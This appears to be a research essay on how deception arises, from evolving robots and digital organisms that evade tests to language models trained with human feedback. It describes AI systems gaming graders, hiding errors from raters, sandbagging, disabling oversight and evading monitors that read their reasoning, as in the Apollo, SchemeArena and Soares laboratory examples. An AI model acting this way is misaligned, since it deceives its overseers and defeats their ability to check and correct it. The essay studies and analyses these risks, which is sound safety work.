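Popular Science (2009) reported that these robots "learned to lie to each other". No robot learned anything, because its genome fixed its responses for life and changed only between generations. A robot that stays dark also makes no false statement. The first robots lit up at random, but the article says the researchers had programmed them to light up at the food, which makes the later darkness look like a broken agreement. The article is also wrong that the robots evolved to look for liars. About a third of them moved away from blue light, but Mitri and colleagues attribute the wide variation in responses to weak selection.

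Some accounts of the 2007 experiment also differ from its reported results. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) describes clans that used their lights to draw strangers away from food after the strangers were introduced. The experiment had no such strangers, and misleading light evolved only in colonies of unrelated robots. Abrams, in *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, describes "cheater" robots that passed poison off as food. Floreano and colleagues report only a tendency to light up far from the food, but Abrams may have had some basis for this. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' stories that Mitri and Keller helped to write, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) mention robots that signalled at the poison once others had come to treat blue as a sign of food. They also mention robots that lit up at the food but drove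 behind it, where others could not see the light, though they cite only a personal communication for this.

The word "deceive" is easier to defend. Yong (2009) uses it in the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another* but explains that the concealment evolved over generations. Artiga and Paternotte's definition also covers the robots' behaviour, since their habit of staying dark persisted because it kept competitors from finding the food. The robots' networks had only about 30 connections, so a very simple network is enough for this kind of deception. *After 150 years of watching*, a review of research on animal behaviour, concludes that comparisons between species should consider how complex a deception is or how many contexts it works in, not just whether it occurs.

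### Digital organisms that behaved differently when tested

Unlike the robots, which deceived each other, computer scientist Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to defeat a test he had set. The organisms were small programs that copied themselves, and they could run and copy faster by performing certain tasks. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to study their resistance to harmful mutations separately from their speed, so he tried to stop them from getting faster.

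According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria made the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and delete the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs, and that they had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They therefore appeared dead in the test but copied themselves quickly outside it.

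Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise because organisms began to perform the tasks only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability p and the test catches it whenever it does. Its chance of surviving the test is 1 − p, and afterwards it gets the benefit a share p of the time, so its expected benefit is proportional to

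p(1 − p)

The expected benefit is largest when the organism performs the task with probability p = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. An organism that always performed the task would never survive the test, and one that never performed it would gain nothing. If an organism had to pass nine tests, the best p would be 0.1 and the expected benefit would fall to about 0.04. More testing would therefore reduce the benefit but not eliminate it.

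Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Behaving differently in the test then gave organisms no advantage, because the same limit applied everywhere.

### What carries over to trained models

Ofria's organisms had no thoughts about Ofria or his test. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, an essay on AI alignment, applies this example to trained models. If developers penalise a model for thinking about how to deceive people, but still reward results that depend on deceiving them, training may produce a model that misleads people without having such thoughts, in which case a monitor that searched its reasoning for deceptive plans would find none.

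The organisms show that selection on outcomes can be enough to produce behaviour that defeats a test, but they cannot show how often this happens in language models, which learn by a different procedure and start from human writing. The robot experiments show that selection on outcomes does not always favour deception. The same robots, with the same lights and the same need for food, evolved useful signals when they shared an interest in each other's success. For a trained model, the corresponding question is whether it can get more reward when its grader is wrong than when its grader is right. A fixed grader also lacks the protection that receivers have in nature, because it will keep rewarding a false signal, however common, until developers change the grader.

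The essay and one of its readers disagree about how reassuring Ofria's solution is. The essay compares it to shutting down an AI when something dangerous starts to happen, and warns that developers might notice the danger too late to stop it. A commenter replied that Ofria had changed the normal environment so that it automatically removed faster organisms, which left them nothing to fake, rather than watching for trouble and stepping in. The commenter is right about the solution, but it worked because Ofria could directly measure what he wanted to limit, wherever the organisms were. Developers have no equally direct way to measure a model's honesty, either in training or in use.

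## From gaming a grader to deceiving a person

Because developers have no direct way to measure a model's honesty, they reward it for what a grader concludes about its work. Models have learned to exploit this in many tests, which suggests that capable agents will also learn to deceive the people who oversee them. The inference has four steps:

1. Training rewards a model for what its grader believes about its work, whether or not the belief is true.
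2. Where a false belief earns more reward than a true one, training strengthens the behaviour that causes it.
3. Behaviour that a model learned against grading programs carries over to people.
4. The behaviour survives when people check the work.

Any of these steps could fail. A model might fool test programs constantly and still give its user an honest account, for example.

### The robot hand

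OpenAI and DeepMind came across an early example of the first two steps while developing a training method that companies later used for chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and video game agents on people's opinions instead of a written score. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices to give each clip a score r, and the agent trained to maximise that score. The reward model predicted that a person would prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

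P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If clip 1 scored 2 points more than clip 2, for example, a person should prefer it 88% of the time.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Another robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it fooled the people judging the clips by putting its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

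Christiano and colleagues had allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over hundreds of choices, but the mistake about the hand was systematic. The pose would look like a grasp to anyone watching from that angle, so the reward model learned to score it highly. The researchers also collected new choices throughout training, which kept agents from exploiting flaws in the reward model. This helps when the reward model's scores differ from people's judgments, but it could not have helped here, because people watching through the same camera would have made the same mistake.

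### When raters see only part of the work

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they call the people who judge the work raters. A chatbot's raters may see even less than the robot's did, because much of an agent's work happens out of their sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what training favours when raters see only part of what happened, such as a log of the agent's commands. In their model, the rater considers which events could have produced the log and scores it by the average value of those events. If G is the true value of what happened and G_obs is the value the rater gives it, the rater can make two kinds of error:

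overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues assume that the same event always looks the same to the rater. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not truly the best, it has at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", the rater overestimates it by more, on average, than the truly best behaviour, which makes it look better. In "overjustification", the rater underestimates it by less, but the work itself is worse. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole weekly meeting proving they did last week's work, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

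In one of their examples, an assistant installs a driver, which is worth 1 to the user, and can then try to install a second program. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages so that a failure leaves no trace in the log, but a hidden failure subtracts 1 more than an open one. Suppose the second installation works half the time. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped after the driver or to have hidden a failure.

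| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value in the rater's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Tries the second installation and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second installation and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training on the rater's judgement therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. An open failure gives a total of −4. A hidden failure gives −5, but the rater estimates it at −2, halfway between −5 and the total of 1 for stopping early.

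The rater prefers open logging only if they are more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents with different levels of suspicion, and the agents switched to open logging where the theory predicted. But suspicion can also do harm. If the second installation works only 10% of the time, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values stopping at −4.4, which is lower than the true average of −2.5 for attempting the second installation openly, so the assistant learns to attempt it. This is called overjustification: the assistant does worse work to show that it has nothing to hide.

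The results depend on the rater not knowing how the assistant tends to behave. A rater who knew this exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge each policy correctly on average, even without seeing the work. Raters can learn some of this from experience, and developers can also try to correct for what raters don't see. Lang and colleagues gave the training algorithm an exact account of the rater's beliefs in four cases, and it found the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, shown in the table, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the algorithm could not infer a separate value for each from the rater's choices.

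### Models that became more convincing but no more correct

The theorem concerns the behaviour that would be optimal for a given rater, which real training may not reach. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared how often people approved a model's work with how often the work was correct, both before and after training.

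One model answered questions about a long passage, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. Raters then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. A second model wrote programs. Raters had ten minutes to check them and could run them on their own tests. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely improved, and raters became more likely to approve wrong work.

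| Task and training reward | Wrong work that raters approved before training | Wrong work that raters approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model for general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so less effort can't explain the change for programs. Wen and colleagues also rewarded other models for true correctness during training. These models became more correct, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This comparison is good evidence for step 2 because it shows that the flawed reward mattered, not just reinforcement learning.

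The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more persuasive. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, which left raters more dependent on their own tests. These programs often passed every test a rater wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set, compared with 58.3% of the full set for the original model's program.

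None of this shows that the models were trying to mislead anyone. A model could learn to write a certain kind of argument because such arguments earned reward, without representing its answer as false. This would be functional deception at most, like the robot hand's. The experiment also made raters easy to fool. The passages were several thousand words long, and even before training, raters misjudged more than 40% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models were also small by 2026 standards, with about 7 billion parameters.

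Later work studied audiences instead of raters. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to sell products, campaign for political candidates and post about the news. A language model simulated an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two competing messages, and training reinforced the message that most of them preferred. The audience saw only the messages, so it could not check them against the facts. The table gives results for a version in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

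| Misleading content | Qwen before training | Qwen after training | Llama before training | Llama after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six comparisons, although the models had instructions to be truthful. El and Zou describe the largest increase as 188.6%, but the rate rose only from 1.66% to 4.79%. It is also unclear whether the falsehoods persuaded the audience. Real people who compared sales pitches from the trained and original Llama models preferred the trained model's in 56.2% of 925 cases. But only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product, so something else must explain most of its advantage. In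 another version, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half while its success with the simulated customers hardly changed.

Competition for an audience can therefore make a model somewhat less truthful, but this supports step 2 less strongly than Wen and colleagues' comparison with training on true correctness does. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) discusses a related way this could happen, in which biased users unintentionally reward dishonesty.

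### From programs to people

Wen and colleagues' programming experiment also tests step 3 directly. During reinforcement learning, the model's reward depended only on whether its program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, so no person judged its work. Yet after this training, people who wrote their own tests were more likely to approve its wrong programs. The model didn't need to understand people for this to happen, because people tend to test the same simple cases.

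Not every trick will carry over to people so easily. Wen and colleagues chose the two tests to resemble human checking, and their results matched people's judgements almost as well as people's judgements matched one another. By contrast, a program that has memorised its test inputs may pass a test script but would look absurd to anyone who read it.

A more serious carry-over would be a model deliberately misleading a person because it has a reason to. Gaming a test might not lead to this, because developers train models to be honest with users, and that honesty may not extend to a test script. In OpenAI's review of its own agents, the deception mostly targeted automated graders.

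However, a model can have a reason to deceive a person who could keep it from getting a reward. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the late version of o3 usually broke its promise to a supervisor when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The supervisor was fictional, but the experiment connects score-seeking to dishonesty towards someone other than the grader.

Other evidence comes from staged scenarios. In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio. According to Summerfield and colleagues, a manager emailed the model to say that the company was doing badly and needed better results next quarter. Another employee then passed on an insider tip about a trade likely to be very profitable. When the model later had to report to the manager, it sometimes reasoned "I can't admit to acting on insider information" and planned a report that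 would not arouse suspicion.

This resembles the situation in the reply to Pope, with insider trading as the forbidden route. Summerfield and colleagues cite it among evidence that models may deceive without being told to. But the scenario included both pressure and temptation, and the model may have been continuing a familiar story about a dishonest trader. The test also can't show that learning to game graders caused the lie, because it didn't compare models that had learned to do so with models that hadn't.

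In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misalignment, reported what it called in-context scheming in five models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one test, Apollo told each model to make public transport more efficient "at all costs" and said that nothing else mattered. The model then found information suggesting that its developers had a conflicting goal, and it had an opportunity to do something unethical, such as disabling a means of oversight. Some models did so to pursue the goal in their instructions.

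A model told that nothing else matters is partly obeying when it disables oversight. The test shows that these models could devise and carry out such a plan, but it provides little evidence of what they would do in a job with ordinary instructions. Another of Apollo's tests is more informative because it includes a comparison. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematics research, and in one condition also told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse in that condition, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. But a model might take the statement about deployment as a hint about what the user wants.

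Apollo and OpenAI later extended this work to newer models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that frontier models showed behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests, and describes an early method for reducing it. OpenAI attributes scheming to training that makes a model trade off competing objectives. On that view, ordinary training pressures could be enough to cause it.

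Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, tested how much the prompts matter. They built 400 scenarios, each with an ordinary task that the agent was supposed to be able to complete honestly. They could add a long-term goal such as self-preservation, pressure to pursue it, hints about how to do so, or monitoring. Adding the goal had the largest effect and led to high rates of scheming in all five models they tested. OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach the rates that Qwen models reached with light ones.

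This largely supports the objection that strong prompts create the result. An agent assigned the goal of preserving itself is also a poor model of one whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet. But agents sometimes schemed even without any of the four additions, which prompting can't easily explain. How often this would happen elsewhere is unknown, because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed when given a long-term goal and a light hint. People who reviewed a sample of the scenarios gave them an average of only 2.70 out of 4 for whether the agent could complete the task, so completing it honestly may have been difficult in some of them.

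### Whether the behaviour survives checking

The robot hand's trick stopped working once raters could judge depth. Wen and colleagues' programs were harder to catch and got past people who wrote their own tests. But the benchmark's full set, which averaged 34 tests per problem, revealed their errors. Misleading work is most likely to pass a check that has the same gaps as the one used in training.

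Developers don't always have the resources for a better check, and they may not know that they need one. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a model's answers can be misled in the same way as raters, and may wrongly believe that the model has improved. Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than chance on their own model. The deception may have been hard to detect, or there may have been no deliberate deception to find because the model didn't represent its wrong programs as wrong.

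A model that chooses to deceive can adapt to oversight. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, several models whose weights are not public schemed more when told that monitors would see their actions but not their reasoning. Ruan and colleagues suggest that an agent can treat partial oversight as another constraint to work around. But telling a model about monitoring might also just give it the idea of concealment. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell some agents about monitoring that would not affect their chance of success. If those agents hid just as much, the notice itself would be the likelier cause.

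Reading the agent's reasoning can help reveal scheming, but not reliably. Ruan and colleagues found that pressure often led models to reason about scheming without acting on it, so a monitor could sometimes detect the tendency before it did harm. In other runs, agents schemed without any sign of it in their reasoning.

### How far the inference reaches

The inference from gaming a grader to deceiving a person is strongest for unintended deception. When developers reward work that passes a partial check, they should expect some of it to mislead people who rely on similar checks, even if the model is unaware that it is misleading anyone. For example, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each program may approve more programs every month even as their quality falls.

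Gaming is much weaker evidence that a model will plan to deceive its overseers. The staged scenarios show that models can plan such deception, but not that gaming causes it. The two tendencies can even move in opposite directions. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ordinary coding practice made both models cheat less on software repairs but lie more. A developer who tracked only cheating would have thought the models were becoming more trustworthy.

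A more direct experiment would be to train one copy of a model against flawed grading programs and another against sound ones, then have both report on their work to a person. If the first copy misreported more often, gaming would have made it less honest with people. Researchers could then guarantee that copy approval whatever it reported, as in Ward and colleagues' test of intent, to help show whether the extra misreports were deliberate.

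## Deceptiveness from general problem-solving

Developers who catch a model planning to mislead its reviewers can penalise that kind of reasoning until it stops. In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares argues that such training could remove every deceptive thought developers can recognise and still leave a system that deceives them. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote the essay after talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that simply training an AI not to deceive had a decent chance of working. He uses deception mainly as an example, and expects the same difficulty with other unwanted behaviour that would help a system do its work.

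### The laboratory story

Soares imagines an AI trying to build something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell. It sends instructions to people who carry out the experiments in a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it not to produce deceptive outputs, and it has acquired internal mechanisms that detect deceptive thoughts as they begin and stop them.

The AI has prepared an unusually long set of instructions. It looks for flaws by simplifying the plan and criticising the simple version, a habit that training has recently rewarded. It notices that the laboratory has taken longer to start work when a message was longer than any before it, and that the delays grow faster than the message length. Extrapolating from this, it estimates a more than 1% chance that the new instructions will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

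In fact, people are reading the long messages and deciding whether to discard them. The AI's developers followed earlier research on how to stop a system from learning to avoid interruptions, so it remembers only the messages that got through, some of them after a long wait. It has also learned to be careful about accidents that tie up valuable resources, so it treats the delays as a serious problem.

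The AI's internal mechanisms stop it from thinking about how to get its instructions past the reviewers, but it can still think about how to avoid a delay. It searches its records and finds that delays depend on a message's length and unfamiliarity, and on the style of questions the operators have asked that day. Its reasoning stalls on this last factor, because pursuing it would require thinking about the operators.

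Another process in the AI monitors for stalled reasoning and tries to restart it. When simpler remedies fail, it restates the problem abstractly, which has worked on many other problems. It represents the situation as a network of points and weighted links with a goal to reach, the same format the AI uses for strategy games and routing data. Some points represent the operators, and the weights represent how carefully each operator tends to check. A brute-force search of the network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long request after about a dozen much smaller ones.

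The plan works by getting the reviewers to check less carefully. The AI's internal mechanisms don't detect the deception, because they learned to recognise it in ordinary thoughts about people and have never had to recognise it in a network. By Ward and colleagues' test, the AI still intends to influence the reviewers' decision, because it would send the long message straight away if the laboratory were guaranteed to start at once.

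In the last part of the story, the AI translates its solution back into the original terms to find out why it couldn't solve the problem there. Every step translates cleanly, so it wasn't missing any knowledge. It examines its own reasoning, discovers that its thoughts don't run normally on certain topics, and sets out to fix this.

Soares uses the story to make a general argument concrete, but calls it fanciful and unlikely, and expects the reasoning of real systems to be stranger and harder to read. A later reviewer, who said the essay had substantially influenced their own views, thought the idea should be developed with less reliance on stories.

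### The argument without the story

The argument has four premises:

1. In some situations, deceiving its overseers would help an AI achieve its immediate goal. This is a fact about the situation, whatever the AI is like inside.
2. A generally intelligent system is good at finding useful facts and taking advantage of them, often by combining familiar methods in new ways.
3. Training against deception creates an aversion to the forms of deceptive thought that come up in training.
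4. Developers cannot remove the general methods that get round this aversion without crippling the system.

If all four are true, a capable enough AI will eventually find a way to benefit from deception without triggering its aversion to it. The methods it combines need not be deceptive themselves. Simplifying a plan, looking for the cause of a delay and restating a problem are useful habits that developers would want an AI to have.

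In terms of the earlier comparison of permitted and forbidden routes, training has taught the AI to apply a very large internal penalty, K, to misleading the reviewers, but the AI doesn't apply it when the same plan is represented as a path through a network. This is another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, except that the developers have blocked thoughts instead of actions.

The fourth premise depends on how much different aversions would harm an AI's performance. Training can easily instil an aversion to obvious deception because this hardly affects performance on the training tasks, whereas an aversion to looking at a problem from a different angle would make the AI much worse at nearly everything. Developers could try to extend the aversion to deception to cover abstract networks, but Soares thinks this might damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route data.

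He also answers the objection that training changes a model gradually, so developers would see deception coming. An AI could develop the habit of restating problems in many small steps while working on tasks unrelated to deception. The first time it used the fully developed habit on a problem where deception helped, its behaviour would change suddenly even though its training had been gradual. In an extreme version, the AI decides it isn't clever enough for a task and writes another AI to do it, without copying over its own aversion to deception. Leaving something out of a new program isn't deceptive in itself, so a mechanism that detects thoughts about manipulating people might not react.

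### Two ways out

Soares describes two solutions to this problem. One is to build an AI whose immediate goals would never be better served by deceiving its operators, which would make the first premise false. Such an AI could consider deception freely and would conclude each time that it didn't help. The other is to ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that leads it to notice and exploit the advantage of deception. He thinks people who expect honesty to be easy to train have this second solution in mind, and that it requires a much deeper understanding of an AI's thinking than they suppose. Developers might have to approve the subjects the AI may think about. They might also need an alarm that goes off whenever a clever new combination of thoughts makes the AI much more confident of success, and a large staff to review each combination.

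Developers can partly achieve the first solution. In the story, the AI wants to avoid the delays mainly because it thinks they could lock up the laboratory for two centuries. If someone told it that people review long messages and that a rejection does no lasting harm, it would lose most of its reason to avoid review. Soares recognises that programmers might anticipate this mistake, especially after reading about it, but expects other mistakes that nobody has anticipated. The AI would still have a smaller reason to avoid review, because review by humans is slow and skipping it would let the AI finish sooner. Developers could remove that reason only by making review take almost no time or by giving the AI a goal that counts review as part of doing the job properly.

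Training a young AI to avoid obvious deception may well be easy, but his argument also implies that success at this stage would be weak evidence of how the AI will behave once it can see the benefits of deception in more abstract terms. He compares this to people who would refuse to stab a hundred civilians but might be willing to drop a bomb that kills tens of thousands.

The corollary makes the argument hard to test, since good behaviour in present models would be little evidence against it. But present models can already restate problems in unfamiliar terms, and researchers can check whether the models' aversion to deception persists when they do. If it failed under even mild rewording, that would support premise 3. If it persisted as the rewording became more abstract, Soares's view should gradually become less plausible.

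### Whether an AI would try to stay honest

Several readers questioned premise 3 in the discussion under the essay. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought the imaginary AI was doomed by the way its motives were set up. It applied all its intelligence to the biological problem and none to being honest, so its problem-solving was bound to override its honesty. If the AI also had a strong desire to be honest, and endorsed that desire on reflection, it would use its intelligence for that as well. It might look for subtle ways its plans could mislead someone, be glad to find them early, and think of clever ways to communicate more clearly with its supervisor.

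Byrnes did not claim to know how to create such a desire. He pointed out that most people find eating ice cream rewarding, but some wholeheartedly endorse their desire for it while others see it as an urge they struggle to control. Penalties for deception might similarly give an AI a desire to be honest, or only an impulse that it finds irritating. He also noted that developers can penalise only the deception they detect, so the AI might learn to avoid getting caught.

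Another participant argued that the AI would be more likely to treat its aversion to deception as an obstacle. On this view, "invent this technology" is a concrete goal that developers can reward fairly directly. "Don't deceive anyone" rules out a large and varied set of behaviours, and in practice developers would add it as a list of penalties. As the AI became more reflective, it would be more likely to keep its main goal than to keep reflexes whose purpose it had to work out.

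Byrnes replied that the conflict is symmetrical, because honesty makes the technology harder to invent and inventing the technology makes it harder to be honest. The stronger desire might win, but he saw no reason why it should always be the desire for the technology. To show that an agent can stably want two things, he gave the example of a utility function

U = log A + log B

where A and B are how far the agent achieves each of two goals. Such an agent makes the same choices as one that maximises A × B. It divides its effort between the goals, and it has no reason to remove either from its own motives.

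This answers the claim that one of the desires must eliminate the other, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. If A is progress on the task and B is honesty, a lie that reduces B by 10% and increases A by 20% multiplies the product A × B by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the agent tells it. The agent would refuse a lie that reduced B nearly to zero unless it increased A enormously. Developers who wanted an AI that never lies to its reviewers would need a motive for honesty that progress on the task can't outweigh.

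Byrnes accepted that penalties may be a poor way to instil a desire. If thinking about deception is unpleasant for an AI, so is checking whether its own plan might be deceptive, and it will tend to avoid the check. He suggested rewarding an AI for acting well instead of punishing it for deceiving. This affects premise 3 because Soares describes training that only suppresses certain thoughts, and his argument is much weaker against training that gives an AI a positive reason to look for deception in its own plans.

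### Whether the aversion could cover workarounds

A second reply in the discussion extends the aversion to deception to cover the workarounds. The AI would check its plans for deception and classify "find something that works like deception but doesn't count as deception" as deceptive too. The commenter compared it to a company whose staff believe there are rules they shouldn't break. One employee proposes describing the business as a set of paths through a network, searching for the best path, and hiring contractors to carry out whatever the search recommends. A colleague objects that this just gets around their rules, unless they also check that the path doesn't require a contractor to break them.

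In reply, another participant argued that a powerful intelligence has to search widely for solutions and will keep finding deceptive ones. If the aversion blocks every search that might find one, the AI will be of little use. If developers relax it to block only searches involving people's minds, the AI won't be much help with work that requires thinking about people, and it could still find a deceptive plan that involves people only indirectly.

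The risk depends on how many deceptive plans the AI encounters. Suppose its aversion to deception catches each one with 99% probability, independently of the others. The AI then has about a 10% chance of accepting at least one deceptive plan if it encounters ten, and a 63% chance if it encounters 100. A technique that works 99% of the time can therefore fail without any hostile search for its weaknesses. But the commenter argued that an AI with this kind of aversion wouldn't look for plans near the boundary and would avoid searches that seemed likely to produce them. That reduces the number of deceptive plans it encounters, which may matter as much as improving the 99% rate.

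Others in the thread doubted that this would be any easier than the original problem. One suggested that a fixed check would eventually fail as the AI grew more capable, so the AI would have to use all its abilities, all the time, to keep to the idea of honesty. That would mean giving it a goal in a deep and general way, which Soares thinks nobody knows how to do. The first commenter partly agreed but thought honesty might be a simple enough goal for an AI to learn through careful early training. They were not confident of this and found Soares's view quite plausible.

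Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, questioned why an AI that couldn't think about deception directly would restate its problem as a network instead of doing something far more mundane. Soares thought the question was fair but left it largely unanswered. The answer affects how much warning developers would get, because more mundane workarounds are easier to find and train against.

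### Deception as something an AI can recognise

According to the third reply, a model deceives someone when that person ends up with a false belief, whatever form the model's thoughts took. An AI that can predict the effects of its actions can also predict this effect and avoid it like any other bad outcome. Such an AI would reject the plan with the weekday and the small requests because it would mislead the reviewers, so the AI wouldn't need special mechanisms to watch for forbidden thoughts.

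This exposes a weakness in the AI's training. The story's developers taught it to avoid thinking about the review process at all, because such thoughts can lead to deception, so it couldn't recognise that its plan would get round the reviewers. An AI that was free to think about what its reviewers believed would be better able to deceive them, but also better able to avoid doing so by accident. The reply works only if the AI cares about the reviewers' beliefs, and the commenter added that whether it remains stable depends on how the system handles conflicts between its motives.

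The follow-up essay that applied Ofria's digital organisms to trained models reaches a similar conclusion. It treats a model's repeated attempts at a task as a search. If a deployed model keeps trying different strategies until one works, it may eventually use one that misleads people, without having worked out how to mislead them. But the essay also holds that such a model can understand that people are being misled, and doesn't think about it. A model whose goals included not deceiving people would have a reason to think about it, and whether it noticed the deception would then depend on its ability.

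The essay therefore recommends aiming for a particular good goal instead of steering away from bad ones, because developers can't recognise every dangerous goal. It proposes that developers find out how a model represents its objective and train the model according to how much they like what they find, which the author expects to be difficult. A reader pointed out that if developers could do this, the AI would be aligned and they wouldn't need to worry about deception separately. The author agreed but thought this kind of deception was worth describing because people easily overlook it.

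### Whether counting possibilities shows anything

One argument for premise 3, made in the discussion under the essay, is that any set of training examples leaves open a vast number of ways to divide situations into two categories, so a model is unlikely to learn the intended category unless it is especially natural. If developers label 10 of 30 situations as deceptive or honest, there are still 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to label the other 20, and only one of them is right in every case.

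In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise reasoning of this kind, specifically the argument that a model which performs well in training is probably a schemer because far more goals would lead it to scheme than to behave well sincerely. They reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can never generalise. For any set of labelled pictures, far more functions label those pictures correctly and new ones wrongly than label both correctly. Yet trained networks usually label new pictures correctly, because training strongly favours some functions over others.

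The criticism also applies to the million ways of labelling 20 situations. Counting them doesn't show which ideas training favours, so it doesn't show that a model will learn a narrow idea of deception. The argument in the discussion partly allows for this by making an exception for natural categories. Experiments are still needed to test whether honesty is natural enough for a model to learn it from the examples that developers can provide. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about many forms of lying, so they probably start with a broader idea of it than Soares's imaginary AI had.

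Belrose and Pope also reject the picture of a trained model as a general planner with a separate inner goal that training may get right or wrong. They regard goals as a way of describing patterns in behaviour. This is a strong objection to theories that derive deception from a hidden goal. It has less force against Soares, whose argument doesn't require the system to have a goal of deceiving, only an immediate objective such as getting some experiments done. But his argument does require the system to keep searching for ways to achieve that objective when its usual methods fail. If a model's persistence is a habit tied to certain kinds of task, it may stop on other tasks and report that it is stuck. In Zhong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could hand back an impossible task, which suggests that how long a model keeps searching depends partly on the options it has.

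Byrnes (2024), in *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI*, makes a related distinction between AI that deceives people and deceptive alignment. Deceptive alignment is a scenario close to scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to protect a different goal. Byrnes considers the arguments for it complex and contentious, and doesn't know which side is right. But he finds much stronger and simpler reasons to expect that powerful AI will sometimes deceive people deliberately unless developers take specific steps to prevent it. So even if Belrose and Pope are right about counting goals, developers would still have to deal with deception that serves an ordinary task.

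### What training against deception has done

OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide its intentions while much of the cheating continued. This supports a modest version of premise 3, but it doesn't show that the model found a new, abstract way to think about cheating. The model may have had much the same thoughts as before and stopped writing them down.

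In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of a more ambitious method, in which they trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. Covert action here means something like deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. On a range of tests that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, and o4-mini's from 8.7% to 0.3%.

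These results are evidence against a very narrow reading of premise 3, because the models applied what they had learned to unfamiliar situations. The method is also closer to Byrnes's recommendation than to the laboratory story, since the models thought explicitly about honesty instead of avoiding the subject. However, the models' reasoning often showed that they suspected a test. The researchers found evidence that this suspicion itself reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

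Suppose, for illustration, that a model acts covertly in 20% of the runs in which it suspects nothing and in 1% of those in which it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 30% of runs, its overall rate of covert action is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 1% = 14.3%. If training raises the share of runs in which it suspects a test to 95% and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to about 2%. The model would look about seven times more honest, but it would still act covertly in 20% of the runs in which it suspected nothing. To tell whether training has made a model more honest or only more suspicious, researchers need to compare runs with the same level of suspicion before and after training.

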